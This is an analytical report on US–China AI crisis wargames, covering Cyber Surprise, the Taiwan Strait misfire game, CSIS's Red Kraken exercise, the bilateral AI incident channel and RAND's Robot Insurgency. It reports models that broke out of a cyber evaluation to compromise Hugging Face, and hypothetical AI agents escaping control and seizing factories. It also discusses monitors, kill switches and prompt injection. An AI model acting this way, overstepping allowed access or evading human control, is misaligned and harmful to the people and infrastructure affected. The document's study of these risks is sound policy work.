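The risk of retaliation is a strong objection to a strike. If LING MAO is repairing Chinese networks very quickly, China will soon have fewer weak points than the United States. In an exchange of cyberattacks, American operators would find fewer targets each week, while American banks and telephone companies would stay as exposed as before. The rapid repairs made players want to strike, but they are also a reason to avoid starting an exchange. A strike would make sense mainly if it disabled LING MAO quickly and for a long time, and players had no good way to estimate the chance of that.

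### Three possible culprits

The attacks in turn 2 made action feel more justified, but the right response depended on who was behind them. If the Chinese state had ordered them, sabotaging LING MAO might weaken its next attack. If a third party had carried them out, the United States would be attacking a country that had only repaired its own computers, and the real attacker would remain free. If LING MAO had escaped its operators' control, Beijing might want it stopped as much as Washington did, and an American operation could interfere with Chinese efforts to shut it down. (RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises deal with attribution when an AI system is itself the attacker.)

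After the exercises, it became easier to imagine an AI system acting without orders. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had found internet access during a cyber evaluation and compromised Hugging Face, an online AI community. They did so to meet the test's objective. An outsider who saw only the intrusion could easily have blamed a government or a criminal group.

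In some other games, by contrast, players responded more slowly and tentatively the less certain they were that a government was responsible. One player described the situation as "hurry up and wait". The finding comes from a report on the website Republic of Agora (2025), part of CSIS's series *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, which used wargames and hundreds of interviews to study how the United States, Russia, China and Iran fight in cyberspace.

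The difference probably arose because many Cyber Surprise players weren't mainly trying to punish an attack. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but the argument for sabotaging LING MAO before the access disappears is the same whether or not China attacked American banks. This makes the use-it-or-lose-it argument particularly dangerous, since better attribution would do little to restrain a player who accepts it.

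The timing also affects how China would interpret an American operation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the key question is how cyber capabilities lead to escalation under particular geopolitical conditions, from relative peace to impending war. Chinese leaders might take the sabotage of LING MAO for aggressive spying in a quiet month, but for the start of a war when Taiwan's systems are failing and both governments are on alert. By turn 2, then, players had more reason to be angry with China, but sabotage had also become riskier.

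### Stealing the model, telling allies and revealing American capabilities

The choice between acquiring LING MAO and disrupting it depends partly on what the United States most lacks. With a copy, analysts would learn what the system could do, and American defenders might use it to repair their own networks, but China would still have the original. Disruption could deprive China of the system for a time, though China could presumably rebuild it, and American analysts would learn less. China might discover either operation, and its leaders might not be able to tell whether the intruder was stealing the system or preparing to sabotage it.

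Of the two, acquiring the model better addresses the players' problem, because it would reduce the ignorance behind most of their disagreements. But it is risky, and players also lacked information about American models, so finding out how those compared would be a more sensible first step.

Players repeatedly asked for playbooks, including one for coordinating with allies. Taiwan would benefit most from an early warning that China could now find and repair flaws very quickly, because Taiwan could then prepare for attacks before the typhoon. But a detailed warning might show how the United States had learned about LING MAO, and a leak could help China find whatever access the United States still had. This is a weaker reason for secrecy than usual, because that access is disappearing anyway. A playbook could settle in advance how much officials may tell each ally and who decides, so that a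 cabinet doesn't have to argue about it in the week before the attacks.

Officials face a related problem in deciding whether to reveal American capabilities. A threat can deter China only if Chinese leaders know about it and believe it. But if the United States demonstrates a way into Chinese networks, China can close it quickly with LING MAO's help. Defensive capabilities are easier to reveal. If the United States announced that American companies could repair their networks just as fast, China would expect an attack to achieve less and would learn little it could use. But the players didn't know whether this would be true, so they could hardly have been confident in recommending the announcement.

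### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026, seven weeks after the Cyber Surprise report, RAND published Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which goes against these players' instincts. Frelinger and Mueller treat an all-out race, driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage, as a danger in itself to the United States. They propose resilience and better defences to deter a conflict over AI and to keep one from disrupting American technological progress.

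Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Submarine-launched missiles are the standard example of weapons that make this possible. Neither side could expect to destroy all of the other's in a surprise attack, so each had less reason to fire early.

Secret access to a rival's network can't be protected in this way, because it lasts only until the rival finds and fixes the flaw. A Rideout approach to Cyber Surprise would therefore have to make losing the access less serious. More resilient banks and telephone networks would limit what an attacker could do with a system like LING MAO, and backup communications would help Taiwan through both the cyberattack and the typhoon. Unlike sabotage, these measures help whichever of the three culprits is responsible.

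The players who wanted to act assumed that China's lead would last, that an operation had a good chance of ending it, and that the United States could bear the retaliation. They also had to assume that anything they might learn by waiting was worth less than the access they would lose. Frelinger and Mueller's approach assumes instead that a country that falls behind can protect what matters most to it and improve its defences quickly enough to keep up with the attacker's AI.

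The approach also requires preparation. A cabinet in turn 1 can't strengthen the country's banks in a week, so a player could accept the whole Rideout argument and still see no good alternative to sabotage at that point.

Resilience may not reduce the temptation to strike, either. In the earlier example, suppose better defences halve the harm from a lasting Chinese lead, from 100 to 50, and leave the harm from retaliation at 20. Acting now would then prevent an expected harm of 15 but cause 20, so officials should hold back. But the same defences would probably also make retaliation less harmful. If the harm from retaliation falls to 10, acting now again looks worthwhile, with a net gain of 5. Resilience discourages a strike only if it reduces the harm from falling behind by more than it reduces the harm from retaliation. Chinese leaders might make the same calculation and wonder whether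 the United States was strengthening its networks to attack safely.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers a partial answer to this problem by combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurance matters because China can't tell what the United States intends from stronger American networks alone. Some agreement seems possible. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to the two leaders' November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It argues that neither country alone can manage the danger of autonomous agents triggering a crisis. In turn 2, a channel already in use would at least let American officials ask whether LING MAO was still under control, though they would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

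Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management are core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. This argument would probably appeal to the Cyber Surprise players more than a request to stop thinking about who is ahead. It also strengthens the case for investing in resilience before any crisis, since the country would benefit from sturdier networks even if nothing like LING MAO ever appeared.

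Cyber Surprise can't show how large the risk of retaliation is, because nobody plays China. Another RAND game, Breakwater, deals with the decision to attack a rival's AI effort. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes its design and some initial observations. The researchers want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they will take.

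## Wargames of US–China crises involving AI-enabled weapons and accidents

In the three games described here, AI controls weapons or carries out attacks during a confrontation between the United States and China, and people decide what the United States does. In Cyber Surprise, by contrast, nobody played China and the main AI system repaired software. The three games come from different organisations, and how much we can conclude from them varies considerably.

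### Autonomous forces in the Pacific

RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. Its first author, Yuna Wong, described a game against a dominant China elsewhere that year, and this is almost certainly the game the paper is based on. The researchers wanted to know what happens to deterrence, which has so far meant people dissuading other people, once machines make some of the decisions.

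Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they used the settings to signal resolve. A government that hands the decision to fire to a machine can no longer hesitate, so its threat becomes more believable, like that of a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. But the other side has to see this commitment. One navy can't easily observe a software setting on another navy's ship, and the owner can change it back in seconds, so the signal probably works better in a wargame than at sea.

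The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. Because RAND reports that this happened during play, it is the most direct evidence from any of the three games that fast machines can worsen a crisis. However, a single game can show only that an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends gaming more scenarios.

The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones. A plausible reason is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which makes it hard for their government not to respond. But RAND concluded that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to defend them. If both findings hold, a government that made the switch could keep its allies' confidence but deter its opponent less.

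### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger game designed as an experiment. The researchers, all at Stanford University, recruited 214 people with backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the military or government and divided them into 48 teams. Participants played deputies to cabinet officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense, and advised the President.

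The crisis takes place in 2026, after months of rising tension over Taiwan. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait, surrounded by Chinese maritime militia boats. The boats manoeuvre dangerously close, and Chinese fighters lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. Militia members fire light weapons at an American helicopter but miss, and the American commander decides not to fire back. His crews are overworked, and their existing defences are too slow for the number of threats.

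The commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links the defences of all his ships. It can choose targets for a person to fire on, or choose and fire by itself. Players learn that running it fully autonomously improves combat effectiveness by 25% to 30%, but that nobody has used it in a crisis. The President gives them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the teams recommend rules for using force, with options ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and fire.

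The researchers randomly varied what the teams heard about the system. Some heard that it assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, others 95% to 99%. Some heard that its crew had only basic training, others that the crew had trained well in conditions much like the crisis.

In the second move, the President has authorised the system regardless of the players' advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to it opens fire on militia boats, causing many Chinese casualties. All teams learn that the weapon did not work as intended. In one version of the scenario, China then exploits the accident. Xi Jinping says in a secret speech that the time is ripe for reunification, and Beijing claims control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan. In the other version, China condemns the United States and announces military exercises, but also calls for calm and moves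 no new forces. Teams choose responses from a list that includes diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an attack.

China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the accuracy of the AI and the training of its crew had no statistically significant effect.

The result about accuracy is surprising, but 48 teams are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. Suppose 24 teams heard each accuracy figure, and half of those with the worse system recommended automatic fire. About 86% of the teams with the better system would have had to recommend it for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

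Players may also have reasoned that an accident was likely either way. If the system assesses 300 approaching boats and aircraft, gets each one right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently, it has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors. A commander who used it for three days should therefore expect some errors, though not all of them would lead it to fire. But on the same assumptions, a system that is right 80% of the time would make about 60 errors, compared with about three for the 99% system, so players who gave the accuracy figure no weight were probably making a mistake.

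The experts were fairly consistent between moves. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% probability of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65% for teams that chose de-escalatory actions. Lamparth and colleagues counted nearly everything in the second move as aggressive, including collecting foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than their size. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. When language models played the same game, they were more inclined than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon.

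Teams facing the same accidental misfire responded differently depending on what China did next, which is some evidence that Beijing's conduct in the first days could affect how far such a crisis escalates. The experiment didn't test how US conduct would affect China's response to the Chinese deaths, because no one played the Chinese leaders. The misfire was scripted, so the game also can't show how likely such an accident is or whether better advice would have prevented it.

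### Members of Congress and the Red Kraken game

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a Taiwan exercise for members of two House committees, one that oversees homeland security and one that studies competition with China. Republicans and Democrats played the United States together. Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the exercise the next day in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* for Nextgov, a government technology news site. The exercise was closer to a wargame because each side responded to the other's choices, though CSIS calls it a tabletop exercise.

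The scenario opens in the summer of 2027. China's largest military exercise yet has in effect quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to send forces. Each side distributes a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five are traditional, such as ports, freight rail and airports. The other five concern data and AI, such as the software that plans shipments, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A side wins a target if it has three more tokens there than its opponent.

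The game had three moves:

1. The members spread their defences across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The members protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and the government.
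3. The members continued to defend broadly. Red Kraken went after undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, aiming to corrupt the data on which officials would base decisions.

China could gain a lot from such attacks without destroying much. A few days' delay at a port spreads to lorries, railways and warehouses, and senior officials lose time working out whether Beijing is sending a message or starting a war.

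Part of Red Kraken's success may have come from the rules. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, in which a defender who spreads resources evenly does badly against an opponent who can predict that. If each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target, the attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four by the required three. Red Kraken used the members' moves and a second AI agent's predictions of what they would do. A competent human attacker with the same information would probably also have looked for gaps in the defense.

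CSIS nevertheless concludes that the game showed "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". To support that claim, CSIS would need to compare Red Kraken's choices with those of China specialists playing the same role, or with later Chinese operations. Another reason to make the comparison is that CSIS built the agent and recommends that Congress fund more games using such agents.

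CSIS describes the members as allocating defences and mentions no option to retaliate. The scenario also involved no accident, since Beijing ordered every attack. The exercise is therefore useful for deciding what American ports and their software suppliers should protect, but of little use for judging whether a clash would spread.

### How an accident could escalate

The usual argument about machine speed starts with two automated defences facing each other. A boat turns sharply, one side's system classifies the turn as an attack and fires, and the other's treats the shot as an attack and fires back. If each reply takes two seconds, the systems make 30 replies in a minute, before any official has joined a call. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a body of writing that warns of such "flash wars". In RAND's game, speed caused unintended escalation. The Taiwan Strait game did not test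 the effect of machine speed, because days pass before the misfire and the players then have time to discuss a plan.

Machines may also fail to signal restraint or to recognise it. In the Taiwan Strait scenario, the American commander signals restraint by not answering the shots at his helicopter, and a Chinese officer could understand that. A defence system set to fire automatically might have shot back. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a situation, but they present this as an implication for deterrence, separately from what they saw in the game. Current AI models can interpret a diplomatic message far better than the systems of 2020, when the forecast was made, but a ship's defences would benefit only if their designers connected them to such a model.

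An accident becomes more dangerous if the other side thinks it was deliberate. None of the games tested this directly. The Stanford researchers told the American players that the weapon had malfunctioned, so any doubt would have been on the Chinese side, whose reaction was scripted. In Cyber Surprise, players didn't know who had attacked, whereas after a misfire at sea everyone knows whose ship fired and the dispute is about why. China would have some reason to be suspicious, since a government that sank militia boats on purpose could also blame a software failure.

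The designers of the Stanford game also scripted the pressure to delegate more to machines. They made the crews tired, the existing defences slow and full autonomy the most effective setting, and then had the President authorise the system anyway. These are reasonable assumptions about a real crisis, but the game is not independent evidence for them. RAND's players, however, chose their own settings, and RAND reports that they used autonomy to look determined. If real commanders do the same, they could hand over more control to machines even when their crews are coping well.

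### The missing Chinese players

These exercises therefore leave China's side of the crisis to scriptwriters and software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

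The Stanford game is one such scenario, but his complaint is fair for games with Chinese participants. A Chinese group might see the militia members' deaths very differently from how American designers imagine, or might not believe that a carrier's defences could fire by mistake. Unofficial meetings could help test this. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened scholars and former officials from both countries to discuss AI and national security. Such a group could play the misfire scenario, with participants representing their own countries. Former officials are not a government, and they might perform for the other side, but they could at least say which explanations they would believe.

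### The US–China incident channel

The nearest thing to an instrument for such a crisis is a communication channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. Both describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

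The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A case like the Taiwan Strait misfire involves both an AI failure and a naval clash, so officials would have to know which line to use.

Specialists have mostly imagined other uses for the planned US–China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack shutting down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

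Triolo also wrote that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on warnings it hasn't received. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they share it, and probably assign technical staff. He thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A navy explaining a misfire would face this problem immediately, since an opponent could learn from a convincing account how to cause the same failure.

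On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

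Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

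Bessent also said that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the new understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

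The Taiwan Strait game shows how little such a promise might cover. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether it would be enough for a person to approve a whole operation or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. In the game, the President approves the use of the system, which then fires on the boats. If approving the whole operation is enough, the accident doesn't break the promise. A ship defending itself may not count as a "major military operation" anyway. Requiring a person to approve each shot would prevent more of these accidents, but it would sacrifice the speed the commander wanted from the system.

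A working channel would help most in the hours after the shooting, when machine speed matters less and doubt about intent matters more. Even then, a message alone might not persuade anyone. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the shooting was an accident. The United States would call it an accident either way, so their estimate should stay at 50%. Now suppose the Americans also switch the system off and withdraw the destroyer. If Chinese leaders think the United States would do this 80% of the time after an accident but only 20% of the time after a deliberate attack, their estimate should rise from 50% to 80%, because these steps are four times as likely after an accident. The channel would be useful largely because each side could quickly point to such steps and ask for others.

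Crisis calls also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls, or a small joint exercise using a fictional misfire, would help build that habit and show whether the people on each end know whom to alert.

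## RAND's Robot Insurgency: a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls

In Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players face a deadly cyberattack without knowing who launched it. A week later they learn that AI agents launched it and that nobody controls the agents. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published the after-action report on 22 October.

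RAND had already used the phrase "robot insurgency" in its work on robotics. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to prepare as robotics and frontier AI converge, and two of the people who wrote it also worked on the exercise. An earlier version, quoted by The Sociable, warned that a single hack or software update might be enough to start "a kind of robot insurgency" directed by adversaries with AGI. In the exercise, no adversary controls the AI agents, so by turn 2 the players have no government to threaten or bargain with.

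### Two turns, a week apart

In turn 1, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. RAND calls these cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that move or control something in the physical world. American intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries. Players discuss who is responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include military action against states that seem implicated, and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents.

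In turn 2, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals, and they don't communicate.

The designers wanted one scenario to cover both a massive cyberattack that uses AI and a loss of control over a powerful AI system. They reasoned that a rogue AGI would act through computer networks, at least at first, so preparations for one risk might help with the other. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a loss of control would look like, but they emphasised it because the harm could be very large.

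### Who played

The four groups differed a great deal in how much government experience they had:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
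| **Total** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in run 4, which was effectively a meeting of officials. The players in the other three runs were mostly analysts, with six officials among the 39, or about 15%.

This makes some findings stronger than others. Players in all four runs wanted better attribution, a way to shut down selected machines, a means of attacking the rogue agents and a channel to Beijing. The officials in run 4 evidently saw these needs too, so these weren't only analysts' concerns. Points raised in just two runs are weaker, because they may have come up only in runs dominated by analysts. They include doubts about civil rights and questions about the public's reaction, though officials may care about these issues even if they didn't mention them in two hours.

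Players struggled to say which infrastructure most needed protection. Some of that ignorance probably exists across the government, but the choice of participants may also have contributed. RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues don't mention any from Homeland Security, Energy or Transportation, the departments that know most about protecting infrastructure, power grids and vehicles.

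### The culprit and the policy towards China

The response players preferred depended mainly on who they thought had attacked:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
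| Rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working closely with it. To contain the agents together, the two countries would probably have to tell each other which systems were infected and which flaws the agents were using. A government preparing for war would hide that information, because its enemy could use the same flaws. Chinese leaders who saw American forces gathering near Taiwan would also have good reason to refuse a request to disconnect their networks, since it could be a trick to weaken them before an attack.

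Smith and colleagues describe the responses as mutually incompatible, but the conflict is mostly between the first and the other two. A cabinet that couldn't tell whether terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible could still start by asking Beijing for help. The most urgent question is therefore whether the Chinese government ordered the attack.

They would rarely be certain who attacked, so they would have to decide how confident to be before confronting China. Suppose the right policy leaves 20 units of harm whoever attacked, cooperating with China when it is responsible leaves 60, and confronting China when it is not responsible leaves 100. If *p* is the probability that China did it, the expected harm is 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) from confrontation and 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) from cooperation. Confrontation is better only if *p* is above two thirds. At 50%, cooperation is better and leaves an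 expected 40 units of harm, which reliable attribution would cut to 20. At 10%, reliable attribution would prevent only four units. It is most valuable at the two-thirds threshold, where either policy leaves about 47 units and reliable attribution would prevent about 27.

The table also leaves out mixed cases. If a Chinese laboratory built an agent and lost control of it, the technical evidence would point to China even though Beijing wanted the agent stopped. Players touched on this problem when they asked for ways to find an agent's origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Tracing an agent and establishing intent require different evidence. Investigators might identify a model from its code or behaviour, but if it was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, identifying it would reveal little about who had started it or why.

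Robert Wright and Shashank Joshi, a journalist at *The Economist*, disagreed in July 2026 about whether a real government would wait to find out who was behind an attack before retaliating. In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Wright imagined a non-state group using an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid. In his scenario, advisers hostile to China blame Beijing, the President retaliates against Chinese grids, and the two countries escalate towards war. Joshi replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has tended to stay limited. Wright answered that this assumes capable intelligence staff and a President who listens to them.

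The RAND runs give each of them some support. Players considered several suspects and looked for steps that didn't depend on who was responsible, as Joshi would expect. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive action. Fear of a second attack could therefore lead a cabinet to act before investigators finish. Past restraint may not be a good guide either, since few known cyberattacks have killed anyone, and players said that this one would be an act of war if China was behind it. The players' patience is weaker evidence, because the exercise explicitly asked them to consider attribution, which nobody has to ask of a real President.

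### No-regret actions

Players also looked for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis proves to be. They found three:

- **Strengthen cyberdefences** around critical infrastructure and military assets, including the systems commanders use to communicate.
- **Isolate data centres** that the attackers may have compromised.
- **Plan how to neutralise** dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

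These actions can still do harm. A data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as the attackers, so isolating it could stop services that people depend on. Switching off its machines in a hurry may also erase evidence that investigators need for attribution. Disconnecting the machines but leaving them running would often be safer, provided the software on them can't do more damage by itself.

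Strengthening defences makes sense under every theory of the attack, but utilities can't do much of it in the week between the two turns. They could change passwords and cut some remote connections within days, while replacing old control equipment could take years. Beijing might also mistake sudden protection of military command systems for preparations to attack, as with stronger networks in Cyber Surprise, so a short message explaining the protection would be worth sending.

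### Shutting down vehicles, robots and power systems

In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control and to disconnect infrastructure before it was compromised. They doubted that the government could do either well. Shutting everything down might contain the attack, but it would also stop working water pumps and power systems. Players therefore asked how to shut down only the riskiest systems, which would require several things:

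1. The government would need to know which cyber-physical systems are in use across the country.
2. Analysts would have to establish which of them the attackers could exploit.
3. Officials would have to reach the companies that make or operate those systems, at very short notice.
4. The systems would need switches that still work after an attacker has taken over the software.
5. Essential services would need manual backups.

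Players had trouble with the second step. Lacking anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list is a reasonable first guide, but it doesn't identify the specific equipment, such as a particular pump, that an engineer would need to disconnect.

The third step may require help from companies in China, the country that officials suspect of the attack. Players noted that many of the robots could be imports, so the government would have to work with foreign manufacturers to shut them down. Some of those manufacturers could be Chinese. American agencies would do better to arrange in advance a way to stop imported machines without the manufacturer's help.

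In the two runs that discussed shutdown switches while backcasting, players had doubts about security, civil rights and feasibility. A government that can stop any car remotely could stop the cars of people on their way to a protest. The security problem is just as serious, because an attacker who captured the switches could halt every vehicle without breaking into each one. Requiring a court order and a public record of each use might reduce the danger of abuse by the government, but it would not stop an attacker. It was also unclear how the government could get all of the many companies that make networked products to build in a switch that works.

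Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. A physical switch is harder to attack from a distance, but someone has to go to the machine to use it. If 500 technicians each need ten minutes per vehicle, they will take more than three hours to stop 10,000 robotaxis. Physical switches therefore work better for power stations and factories, where staff are already on site, than for vehicles scattered across a city.

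Players also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Nobody could give them an estimate, so they could not judge whether a shutdown would do more harm than the attack.

Some politicians have since taken up the idea of shutdown, though they would apply it to AI models rather than to the machines those models might control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing, from companies that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

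The attack in the exercise would qualify as an incident. The bill's threshold for unintended behaviour is ten deaths, and the bill also covers loss of control without any deaths. But the Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred before ordering a shutdown. In turn 1, officials don't know whether an AI system was responsible, let alone whose it was, so the shutdown power also depends on attribution. Developers would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but in the exercise the agents spread around the world within seven days.

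By turn 2, an order might achieve little, because the developer could turn off the model on its own servers but copies on other people's machines would keep running. The bill would be more useful to investigators, because a company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activity data. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee.

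Developers are also building their own tools, and these too work best before an agent escapes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's planned procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This works only if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, and the monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never.

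A more ambitious proposal would cut off an agent's computing power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security suggested chips that stop working without a valid licence. Such chips could help even after an agent escaped, if it needed them to run. But Axios notes that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips, and that older chips without it would still be in use.

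### Analysing and fighting the agents

Players wanted the government to be able to capture copies of a rogue model and analyse them quickly. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so some players suggested a standing partnership with those companies instead of a purely government team. Officials would also need the owners of infected networks to tell them what the agents were doing. A partnership seems more realistic, but it would be a problem if one of the partners had built the model and was trying to avoid blame.

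In turn 2, players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology, partly so that they could communicate with them. Knowing the motives would also help defenders decide what to protect, because agents that are gathering computing power will probably attack different targets from agents that are trying to disable the armed forces.

Every group also wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options at the extreme end of this range: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

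The first two would destroy much of what the players were trying to save. A pulse strong enough to disable the agents' computers could also disable hospitals and power grids, and an internet shutdown would cut off most of the people trying to coordinate a response. If one country acted alone, it could also ruin the cooperation with China that players considered vital. Defensive AI would do less damage, and some players in every run thought defenders would need it. They asked for a playbook for continuing to develop and deploy such systems during an attack. The playbook would have to set aside some trusted data centres for this work, because other parts of the response involve isolating data centres.

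Only one of the four groups pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks. Every group had recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, which would be very hard without those networks. That group asked for secure communications equipment that works straight out of the box. A point raised in only one run can therefore be among the most important. The government can easily check this one by testing whether officials, power companies and allies could reach one another with the normal networks switched off.

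In every run, players also asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care. The backups would have to be separate enough that agents in the main system couldn't reach them. Players also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency, and a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI in advance. The US–China incident channel announced in September 2026 could eventually serve that purpose.

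### Plans for the public, diplomats and armed forces

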